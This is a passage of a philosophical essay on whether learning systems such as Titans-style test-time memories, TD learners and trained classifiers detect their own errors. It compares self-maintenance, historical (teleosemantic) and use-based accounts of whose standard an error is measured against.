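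*ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, measures surprise over a window of several tokens instead of one. The paper calls the process "test time memorization" rather than training because skills usually don't carry over once the memory is cleared. This limits what the model can learn from its errors, but it still uses them until the memory is cleared.

### How much the error contributes

A memory can also change during use without comparing its prediction with the value it should return. Some designs use an inner loss that rewards a large product of the prediction and the value. The gradient of this loss contains the key and the value but not the prediction. With a step size of 0.1, a key of 2 and a value of 3, each repetition adds 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6 to the weight, which goes from 0.5 to 1.1, 1.7 and 2.3, past the correct value of 1.5. If the loss is instead half the squared difference between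 the prediction and the value, the first two steps are 0.4 and 0.24, shrinking as the prediction improves. Both losses produce gradient updates, but only the squared difference makes the updates respond to an error. *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) shows that the delta rule, a simpler and older rule for writing to memory, is exactly one gradient step on the squared difference.

The comparison can also disappear when engineers process several tokens at once to save time. Suppose two tokens, each with a key of 2 and a value of 3, reach an empty memory, whose weight is 0. If the model handles them in turn, the first raises the weight to 0.6. The error for the second is then 1.8, and the weight rises to 0.96. If the model compares both with the empty memory, each adds 0.6 and the result is 1.2. *DeltaTTT* (2026) makes the general point that updates calculated from the same empty starting memory are just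 sums of keys and values.

In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) tested how much the comparison matters in trained models by removing the memory's prediction from the update while two language models read about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. The models used test-time-training (TTT) layers, which are closely related to the Titans memory. The code for TTT layers is public, whereas *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. Hu measured perplexity, which rises with the average cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

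| Change during use | Perplexity, model with 760 million weights | Perplexity, model with 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction removed from the update | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction removed, update rescaled to its usual size | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No updates to the memory | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Updates reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

The models depend heavily on updating their memory, but on this text they lose only about 3% without the prediction. Most of the benefit seems to come from storing new information rather than correcting old information. However, the experiment may understate the role of comparison. These layers rescale the memory's output before computing the loss, and this rescaling still removes the part of the target that lies in the same direction as the current prediction, so Hu does not claim that the remaining update corrects nothing. A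 novel may also contain few cases where a memory needs to replace an old fact with a new one, and Hu did not test such replacements in the language models.

The outer training also affects whether the prediction has any influence. Hu shows that at the initial settings, the rescaling almost cancels the prediction's contribution to the update. This contribution can survive only after training has changed those settings. In three trained models, its average size was between 25% and 32% of that of the whole gradient. The outside loss therefore helped produce an internal error signal that was almost absent at the start.

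### Can linear attention explain the error away?

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to redescribe these memories. It proves that a broad class of them can be rewritten as linear attention if the memory's last layer is a plain multiplication by weights. On this view, the model mixes information from earlier tokens, and it is misleading to say that it learns from an inner loss.

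Their experiments support this for the models they studied. Taking more gradient steps during use lowered the inner loss but made the models worse at their tasks. They also retrained models from scratch with the inner updates reversed, so that each update increased the inner loss. With reversed updates, a language model's perplexity was 16.19 and an image classifier scored 79.61%, compared with 16.43 and 79.34% with normal updates. If these models had relied on reducing an error, reversing the updates should have harmed their performance.

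But both models use the inner loss that contains no prediction. Reversing the update in such a memory only flips the sign of each stored value, and the rest of the network can learn to flip it back. Hu proves that, under certain conditions, the two versions can produce identical outputs. The result shows that having an inner loss and a gradient is not enough for error detection, but it leaves open whether a memory with a squared loss detects errors.

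For a squared loss, the rewriting keeps the comparison. In the plain version of the example, the first token raises the memory's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, so a query of 4 returns 3.6. Written as linear attention, this is the original memory's answer plus a contribution from the token:

0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 × 2 × (3 − 1) = 3.6.

The error, 3 − 1, is still part of what the operation adds up when it is called attention.

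Reversing the updates also seems to matter more when the loss contains a prediction. Hu's small classifiers, trained with a plain squared loss, reached about 79% accuracy with normal updates and 70% with reversed ones. Reversal hurt Hu's language models far more, but they were not retrained to adapt to it. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans, which uses a squared loss, but have not tested this.

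## Whose standard the error is measured against

A TD learner computes its own errors, but a designer chose the reward. A Titans memory compares its output with a value the network computed, but engineers chose the loss that requires the comparison. One may doubt that an error belongs to the system if someone else decided what counts as one.

### Outside standards and outside observers

This doubt combines the complaint that somebody other than the system set the standard with the complaint that the error is observer-relative. Only the first applies to a thermostat. The householder chose 20 degrees, but the heating comes on in a cold room whether or not anyone is at home. By contrast, if a stone used as a doorstop is too light and the door pushes it aside, this counts as a failure only because someone wanted the door to stay open.

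Like the thermostat, the harness can work without an observer, raising the toy network's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 when no engineer is present. It is less clear what the error is about. Suppose labellers marked each picture in a training file 1 if it showed a dog and 0 if it didn't. If the same digits had instead recorded which pictures came from a particular camera, every loss, derivative and weight change would have been the same. The mismatch between the output and the stored digit exists without an observer, but whether it is also a mistake about a dog depends partly on what the labellers meant by the 1.

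A network can classify pictures correctly and still disagree with their labels. Suppose a file contains pictures of dogs and wolves, and 20 of the dogs are huskies that the labellers mistook for wolves. A network that starts out classifying every picture correctly disagrees with the file about the huskies, and training changes its weights until it classifies them as wolves.

| | Before training | After training |
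|---|---|---|
| Outputs that match the label | 80 | 100 |
| Pictures classified correctly | 100 | 80 |
| Dogs recognised as dogs | 60 | 40 |

The loss has fallen, but the network has become worse at recognising dogs. The training process detected and removed 20 real mismatches between the network's outputs and the labels, and each removal produced a mistake about a husky. A claim that the network's errors decreased therefore needs to specify whether they are measured against the labels or the actual animals.

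In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish dependence on people from dependence on an observer in a related debate, over whether a language model's internal states are about anything in the world or people merely read meaning into them. A model trained on text is connected to the world only through what people have written, but most people have never been near enriched uranium either, and their thoughts are still about uranium because they learned of it from others. They conclude that relying on people is part of how a state gets its meaning and does not show that the meaning exists only for an interpreter. The same holds for standards of error, though a standard people supply may not be the one they intended, as with the huskies.

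Philosophers disagree about what could make a standard a system's own. Some say it is the system's need to stay in existence, and others say it is the history of selection or training that shaped the system. A more permissive view is that the standard can come from anywhere as long as the system uses the error.

### Staying in existence

Bickhard treats a representational error as a failure of function. The frog's brain indicates that a tongue flick will lead to eating. If the frog flicks its tongue and doesn't eat, the indication has failed to serve its function. If that function depended on the frog's ancestry, the frog would need to know its ancestry to detect the failure. Bickhard therefore wants an account of function that refers only to present processes.

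Bickhard's example is a flame. A water molecule can last in isolation, but a flame goes out unless it keeps exchanging material and energy with its surroundings. It also helps maintain the conditions it needs. Its heat keeps the temperature above the point of combustion and, in ordinary air and gravity, makes the air circulate, which brings in oxygen. A chemical bath that someone keeps topping up also needs a constant supply, but it does nothing to maintain that supply. In Bickhard's account, a process serves a function for a system like the flame if it helps the system continue to exist. Whether a flame keeps burning is a natural fact that doesn't depend on anyone's assessment.

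Self-maintenance provides a standard that nobody set, but it isn't sufficient for error detection. A flame maintains itself, yet under a jar it goes out without detecting that anything is wrong. Bickhard does not claim that self-maintenance is sufficient. He needs it to explain why some outcomes count as failures at all.

The account has a gap even for that purpose. A kidney that has never filtered blood does not contribute to the body's survival, and neither does a pebble in a shoe. To say that the kidney is failing and the pebble is not, we have to say that the kidney has a function it does not serve. Bickhard answers that the kidney has this function because it belongs to a class of similar parts that typically serve it, and he acknowledges that many issues remain. One of them is what makes a diseased kidney a member of the class. The obvious answer, common descent, would bring back the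 history he wanted to do without.

Enactive philosophers develop the same idea for agency. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, an agent's norms must arise from the way it produces and sustains itself, a requirement called the normativity condition. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it feeds the metabolism that sustains it, and some compounds are bad for it because they break down its membrane, whether or not anyone labels them good or bad.

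Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail this condition because a model does not risk falling apart if it acts badly, does not set its own goals, and has a loss function that is "completely extrinsic to the operations of the system". They also point out that models tend not to notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them.

Barandiaran and Almendros's point about risk is right for an ordinary network. A file of weights on a disk lasts without doing anything, so it is more like the water molecule than the flame. The toy network keeps its weight of 1.5 whether its answers are right or wrong. Their point about unnoticed mistakes is weaker, because it concerns whether a system detects its mistakes, not where its standard comes from. A system could find mistakes by a standard its trainers gave it, and Barandiaran and Almendros themselves report that developers now often build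 self-review into reasoning models.

Suppose the harness deletes any network whose loss stays above 1. Low losses would then help a network survive, so accuracy might seem to serve a function for it in Bickhard's sense. A defender of his account can reply that the developers maintain the network from outside, as with the chemical bath. A farmer also keeps a dairy cow alive only while she is worth feeding, but the cow digests the feed and heals her own wounds. The threat of deletion adds no comparable process to the network.

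Standards that have little to do with survival are harder to explain on this view. Pacific salmon die after spawning, and a pianist who hits a wrong note is in no danger. Bickhard mentions that organs may contribute to the life of the species as well as the organism. That helps with the salmon, but then the system that stays in existence is the species, not the fish. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain the pianist, because they hold that a person's habits also form a self-sustaining whole with its own norms, so the wrong note goes against what she is trying to be.

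But if habits can ground norms, machines become harder to exclude. The learner that wrongly estimates the right lever at 0.2 always presses the left one, so it never has the experience that would change its preference. Its own activity therefore sustains the preference. A single preference is far from the network of habits that Barandiaran and Almendros have in mind, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

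### A history of selection or training

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske look for the standard in the past. Their work belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that explains what a state represents by the state's function, and explains that function by how the state came about. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes two requirements. The mechanism that produces the state needs the right history of selection, and the rest of the system has to use the state in the right way.

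Frogs, for example, snap at small, dark, flying things, and natural selection preserved this disposition because such things were usually flies, or at least nutritious. A frog that snaps at an air-gun pellet has therefore made a mistake, whether or not anything in the frog registers it. Because this view allows error without detection, it conflicts directly with Bickhard's criterion.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) extends the approach to trained networks. It draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who describes three processes that can preserve a disposition and so determine what counts as success: natural selection, contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Training is a form of learning from feedback, so it can set a standard for a network as evolution did for the frog.

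In the paper's next example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while most people, unaware of the change, still write that the capital is Warsaw. A language model trained only to predict the next token also answers "Warsaw". This is a success, because its training favoured likely continuations and "Warsaw" is still the most likely one. If trainers had also fine-tuned the model with people's ratings of its answers, and the raters had favoured true ones, the same answer would be a failure. The same answer could therefore be an error for one model but not for another, depending on how each was trained.

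Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion. They call next-token prediction a model's proximate function and argue that fine-tuning for truthfulness gives the model a further function that depends on how the world is. If the fine-tuned model then produces a falsehood, it misrepresents the world. In a later Brains Blog post about the paper, they add that the success conditions of such models may be "alien". A model might track features that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept, so an observer who judged it by human concepts would misidentify its errors.

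The huskies are a good test of this view. Training made the network answer "wolf" to huskies because that answer matched the labels. By the standard of its history, the network therefore succeeds when it calls a husky a wolf, whatever the labellers hoped to teach it. If the labellers had instead mislabelled one picture in 20 at random, the "dog" response would have persisted mostly because the pictures showed dogs. Correctly answering "dog" to a mislabelled picture would then be a success by the standard of the network's history, but the loss would count it as an error. The historical standard can therefore conflict with the loss on a single output, even though the loss did much to create that standard.

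Human ratings raise the same issue, since raters reward what they believe to be true. If their mistakes are scattered, the truth of certain answers still explains why they persisted, but if the raters share a misconception, training favours it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that fine-tuning ties a model's function to the facts is therefore plausible only for subjects on which the raters are mostly right. The model itself doesn't have to be right very often. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals frequently react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator.

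In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune the internal states of a PID controller, a common device for regulating machinery, so that they guide successful behaviour. People judge the success of both networks and controllers, so he asked what the difference was. A supporter of the historical view could accept that a controller's states have functions and can fail to perform them. Accepting this would be a problem only for someone who wanted history alone to distinguish networks from simpler devices.

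### Whether a system must be able to consult its history

Bickhard's main objection to the historical view is that no system can compare its present state with its evolutionary or learning history. A frog knows nothing about what its ancestors ate, so only an outside observer could make the comparison. He therefore thinks historical theories describe error for the observer, not for the frog. He adds that history can affect the present only through processes that exist now.

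Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya apply this objection to neural networks. They imagine a network that estimates age from pictures of faces and answers "old" for a young face with painted wrinkles. In their view, the network "did not make any mistake from its own perspective", because it responded correctly to the wrinkles. It assumes nothing about the face beyond what is visible, so it could not detect that the face was young.

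The objection succeeds against the view that a history of training enables a network to detect its errors. The age network's training history may explain why "old" was the wrong answer, but that explanation isn't available to the network when it answers. A training history therefore cannot replace a signal like the TD error.

Bickhard is right that a network cannot use its training history, but wrong to conclude that a standard set by that history is merely something an observer ascribes. A mark on someone's arm is a scar only if a wound caused it. An identical-looking mark made with make-up is not a scar. Only an investigator could establish the difference, but the difference exists without one. Similarly, whether a network's training favoured true answers or merely likely ones is a fact about its past, even if no one ever investigates it.

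Sudden copies are a more serious problem for the historical view. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Swampman, an imaginary creature physically identical to an ordinary person but with no history. According to classical teleosemantics, nothing in Swampman's head represents anything. Shea accepts part of this, conceding that a newly created Swampman would not yet have settled representational content. Bickhard's account of function avoids the problem because it refers only to present processes. On his account, if a lion suddenly came into existence, its heart would serve a function as soon as it started beating.

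This case is less fanciful for networks. Suppose a program sets the toy network's starting weight at random, and the weight is 1.5. Given the input 4, the network returns 6, just as the trained one does. If a network gets its standard only from training, the trained network's 6 can be right or wrong, but the untrained network's 6 can be neither. This seems odd if we want to know which network to rely on. It seems less odd if we want to know why a network returns 6, since only the trained one does so because such answers matched targets in the past.

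### Using the error

A ship's autopilot holds whatever heading the navigator enters. If she enters 90 degrees and the wind pushes the ship to 84, the autopilot measures the difference and turns the rudder. The autopilot has no need to stay in existence, and its past plays no part in the correction. On the permissive view, it still detects an error, because the difference guides what it does next. Someone who holds this view can accept that the reward criteria Rafiee and Sutton describe come from outside the learner, but deny that this prevents the learner from detecting errors.

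Bickhard gives this view some support by counting servomechanisms, devices such as the autopilot that correct their own deviations, among the systems in which error can guide activity. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya go further. They designed their salt-detecting circuit by hand and decided which properties would define salt for it, yet they hold that such error units help to make representations that can be wrong from the system's own perspective. They also suggest that these units could drive behaviour. For example, a unit that signals missing salt could prompt someone curing meat to fetch some.

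On this view, a great many devices detect errors, but each detects only the error that its comparison measures. This answers the obvious objection that the view makes error detection too common. If the navigator meant to enter 80 degrees but entered 90, the autopilot will steer the ship to 90 and correct any drift towards 80. It cannot detect that the number entered was a mistake. Likewise, the training process that learned from the husky labels detected disagreements with the labels, not errors about dogs. The permissive view is mistaken only when someone describes the detected error as the one the designer hoped to measure.

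A supporter of the self-maintenance view may reply that nothing goes badly for the autopilot when the ship drifts. That seems true, but "error" can mean either a result that is bad for a system or a result that the system can register and correct. The autopilot has errors only in the second sense, while a plant slowly poisoned by something it cannot detect has them only in the first. An animal that is made sick by a food, feels ill and stops eating it has errors in both senses.

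The three views give different verdicts on the same events.

| Event | Staying in existence | History | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal drinks a sweetener that contains no energy | Failure, since the drink does not nourish it | Failure, if sweet tastes became rewarding because they came with energy | No error, if the taste is as sweet as the animal expected |
| A jar cuts off a flame's oxygen | Failure | No standard | No error, since nothing registers it |
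| The trained network calls a husky a wolf | No standard | Success | No error in training, and no comparison afterwards |
| The autopilot steers to 90 degrees when the navigator meant 80 | No standard | Success, if engineers selected the design for holding the heading entered | No error |

### Evolved standards and programmed ones

Animals do not choose what hurts them or tastes good to them. Natural selection set these standards before they were born. If a standard that came from outside a system could not belong to it, animals would have few standards of their own. Anyone who denies that programmed rewards can be a system's own standards therefore needs to find some other difference between those rewards and the standards of animals.

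Programmers have intentions and evolution does not, but this difference does not seem to affect whose standard an error is measured against. Shepherds deliberately bred dogs to be eager to herd, but they did not plan the dogs' hunger. When a sheepdog runs to gather scattered sheep, its eagerness belongs to the dog as much as its hunger does.

Another difference is that evolved standards serve the animal that has them. Pain usually accompanies damage to the animal's body, whereas a programmer can reward a machine for anything, including its own destruction. The self-maintenance view emphasises this difference, which is real, but evolved standards match an animal's interests only roughly. A taste for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce, but it now harms many people. Evolution also favours whatever leaves more descendants, even if it kills the animal, as with salmon that die after spawning.

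For error detection, the most important difference between an animal and an ordinary network is whether the learner keeps the standard after it has been shaped. An animal keeps its pain and taste systems, so it can use them to detect that something has gone wrong long after natural selection produced them. An ordinary network's loss function stays in the training harness. Designers can remove this difference, because it depends on whether the learner has the standard, not on where the standard came from. A robot with a built-in sensor that counts the cans it collects carries part of its standard with it, even though its designers chose the reward.

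Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto put evolved and programmed rewards into one framework in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They distinguish fitness, which measures how well an agent does by the standard of evolution or a designer, from the reward the agent learns from. They searched automatically for the reward function that gave learning agents the greatest fitness across a range of environments. The best reward function can differ from the fitness function and produce fitter agents than the fitness function would if it were used as the reward.

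Suppose designers want a robot to find as many batteries as possible in a building where most batteries are in closed cupboards. If they reward it only for finding batteries, it may wander for days before it finds one and can start learning. If they also give it a small reward for opening cupboards, it may find many more. The robot then has a TD error when a cupboard turns out to be locked, even if the cupboard is empty and the designers have lost nothing. Similarly, an animal can be disappointed to lose something that would have done it no good.

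In both the animal and the robot, then, an outer standard shaped an inner one, the reward system, and the learner has access only to the inner one. The animal's rewards came from evolution through survival, and the robot's came from its designers through planning or search, but this difference does not make the resulting errors more or less available to the learner.

### Rewards for learning

Some designers give a learner rewards that depend on its own knowledge instead of on points, cans or batteries. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation, and it seems to let a learner acquire its own standard. One version rewards learning progress, which is a fall in the learner's prediction errors.

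Suppose a robot can look at a blank wall, a screen of random static or a toy that moves according to a rule. The robot measures its average prediction error before and after watching each one.

| What the robot watches | Error before | Error after | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random static | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moving toy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The robot learns to watch the toy. When it can predict the toy perfectly, the reward stops and it has a reason to look for something else. If the designers had rewarded large prediction errors instead, it would have kept watching the static forever, because static is always unpredictable.

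The robot chose to watch the toy without being told it was worth watching, and another robot with different experience might choose something else. In this sense the reward comes from the learner. But the designers decided to reward a fall in error and set how long the robot would watch before measuring its error again. If it measures again after a minute, it will get no reward for watching a toy that takes an hour to understand. If the designers reversed the sign of the reward, the same robot would avoid everything it could learn. Learning progress is still a designed standard, because the robot has no way to discover that one of these choices was a mistake.

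The same is true of human curiosity, if it evolved because it helped people's ancestors. A child frustrated by a puzzle did not decide to find unsolved puzzles frustrating. "Intrinsic" therefore describes what the reward depends on, not who decided that the learner should seek it.

### Whether a low reward is bad for the learner

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learners as pursuing their own goals. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) take these descriptions at face value for the sake of illustration, and treat the reward function as the agent's self-interest. An action in a given state is then good for the agent if its reward is positive and bad if its reward is negative. An action that is bad in this local sense can still be good overall if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward in the long run, and Knoks and Slavkovik suggest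 that any action in this policy is right for the agent.

The paper raises a problem with its own proposal. Going for a run can be bad for someone because it is uncomfortable and good for her because it improves her health, but a single reward number can rate an action as good or bad in only one respect. The paper also expresses doubt that reasons for and against an action are just numbers that one can always add up.

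The sign of the reward is a further problem, because designers can change it without changing which policy is best. Suppose a task never ends, the discount factor is 0.9, and every reward is either −1 or +1. If the designers add 2 to each reward, the rewards become 1 and 3. The value of every policy rises by 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Yet actions that earned −1, and so counted as bad for the agent, now earn 1 and count as good for it. The rewards can therefore support comparisons between policies, but not the claim that a particular reward was bad in itself.

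A reward and its TD error can also have opposite signs. If a learner estimates that its last action before the end of a task will bring −3, and the reward is −1, the TD error is −1 − (−3) = +2. On Knoks and Slavkovik's local reading, the outcome was bad for the learner, but it was better than estimated, so the learner raises its estimate. A negative reward is therefore not the same as an error that the learner has detected.

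Knoks and Slavkovik also represent morality with a separate reward function, in which a positive reward indicates that an action is morally good. Designers could use the same numbers to represent either the agent's interests or morality, and an agent trained on them would compute the same TD errors and learn the same policy. The errors would be equally available to the agent in both cases, but whether they concerned its interests or its duties would depend on how the designers interpreted the reward.
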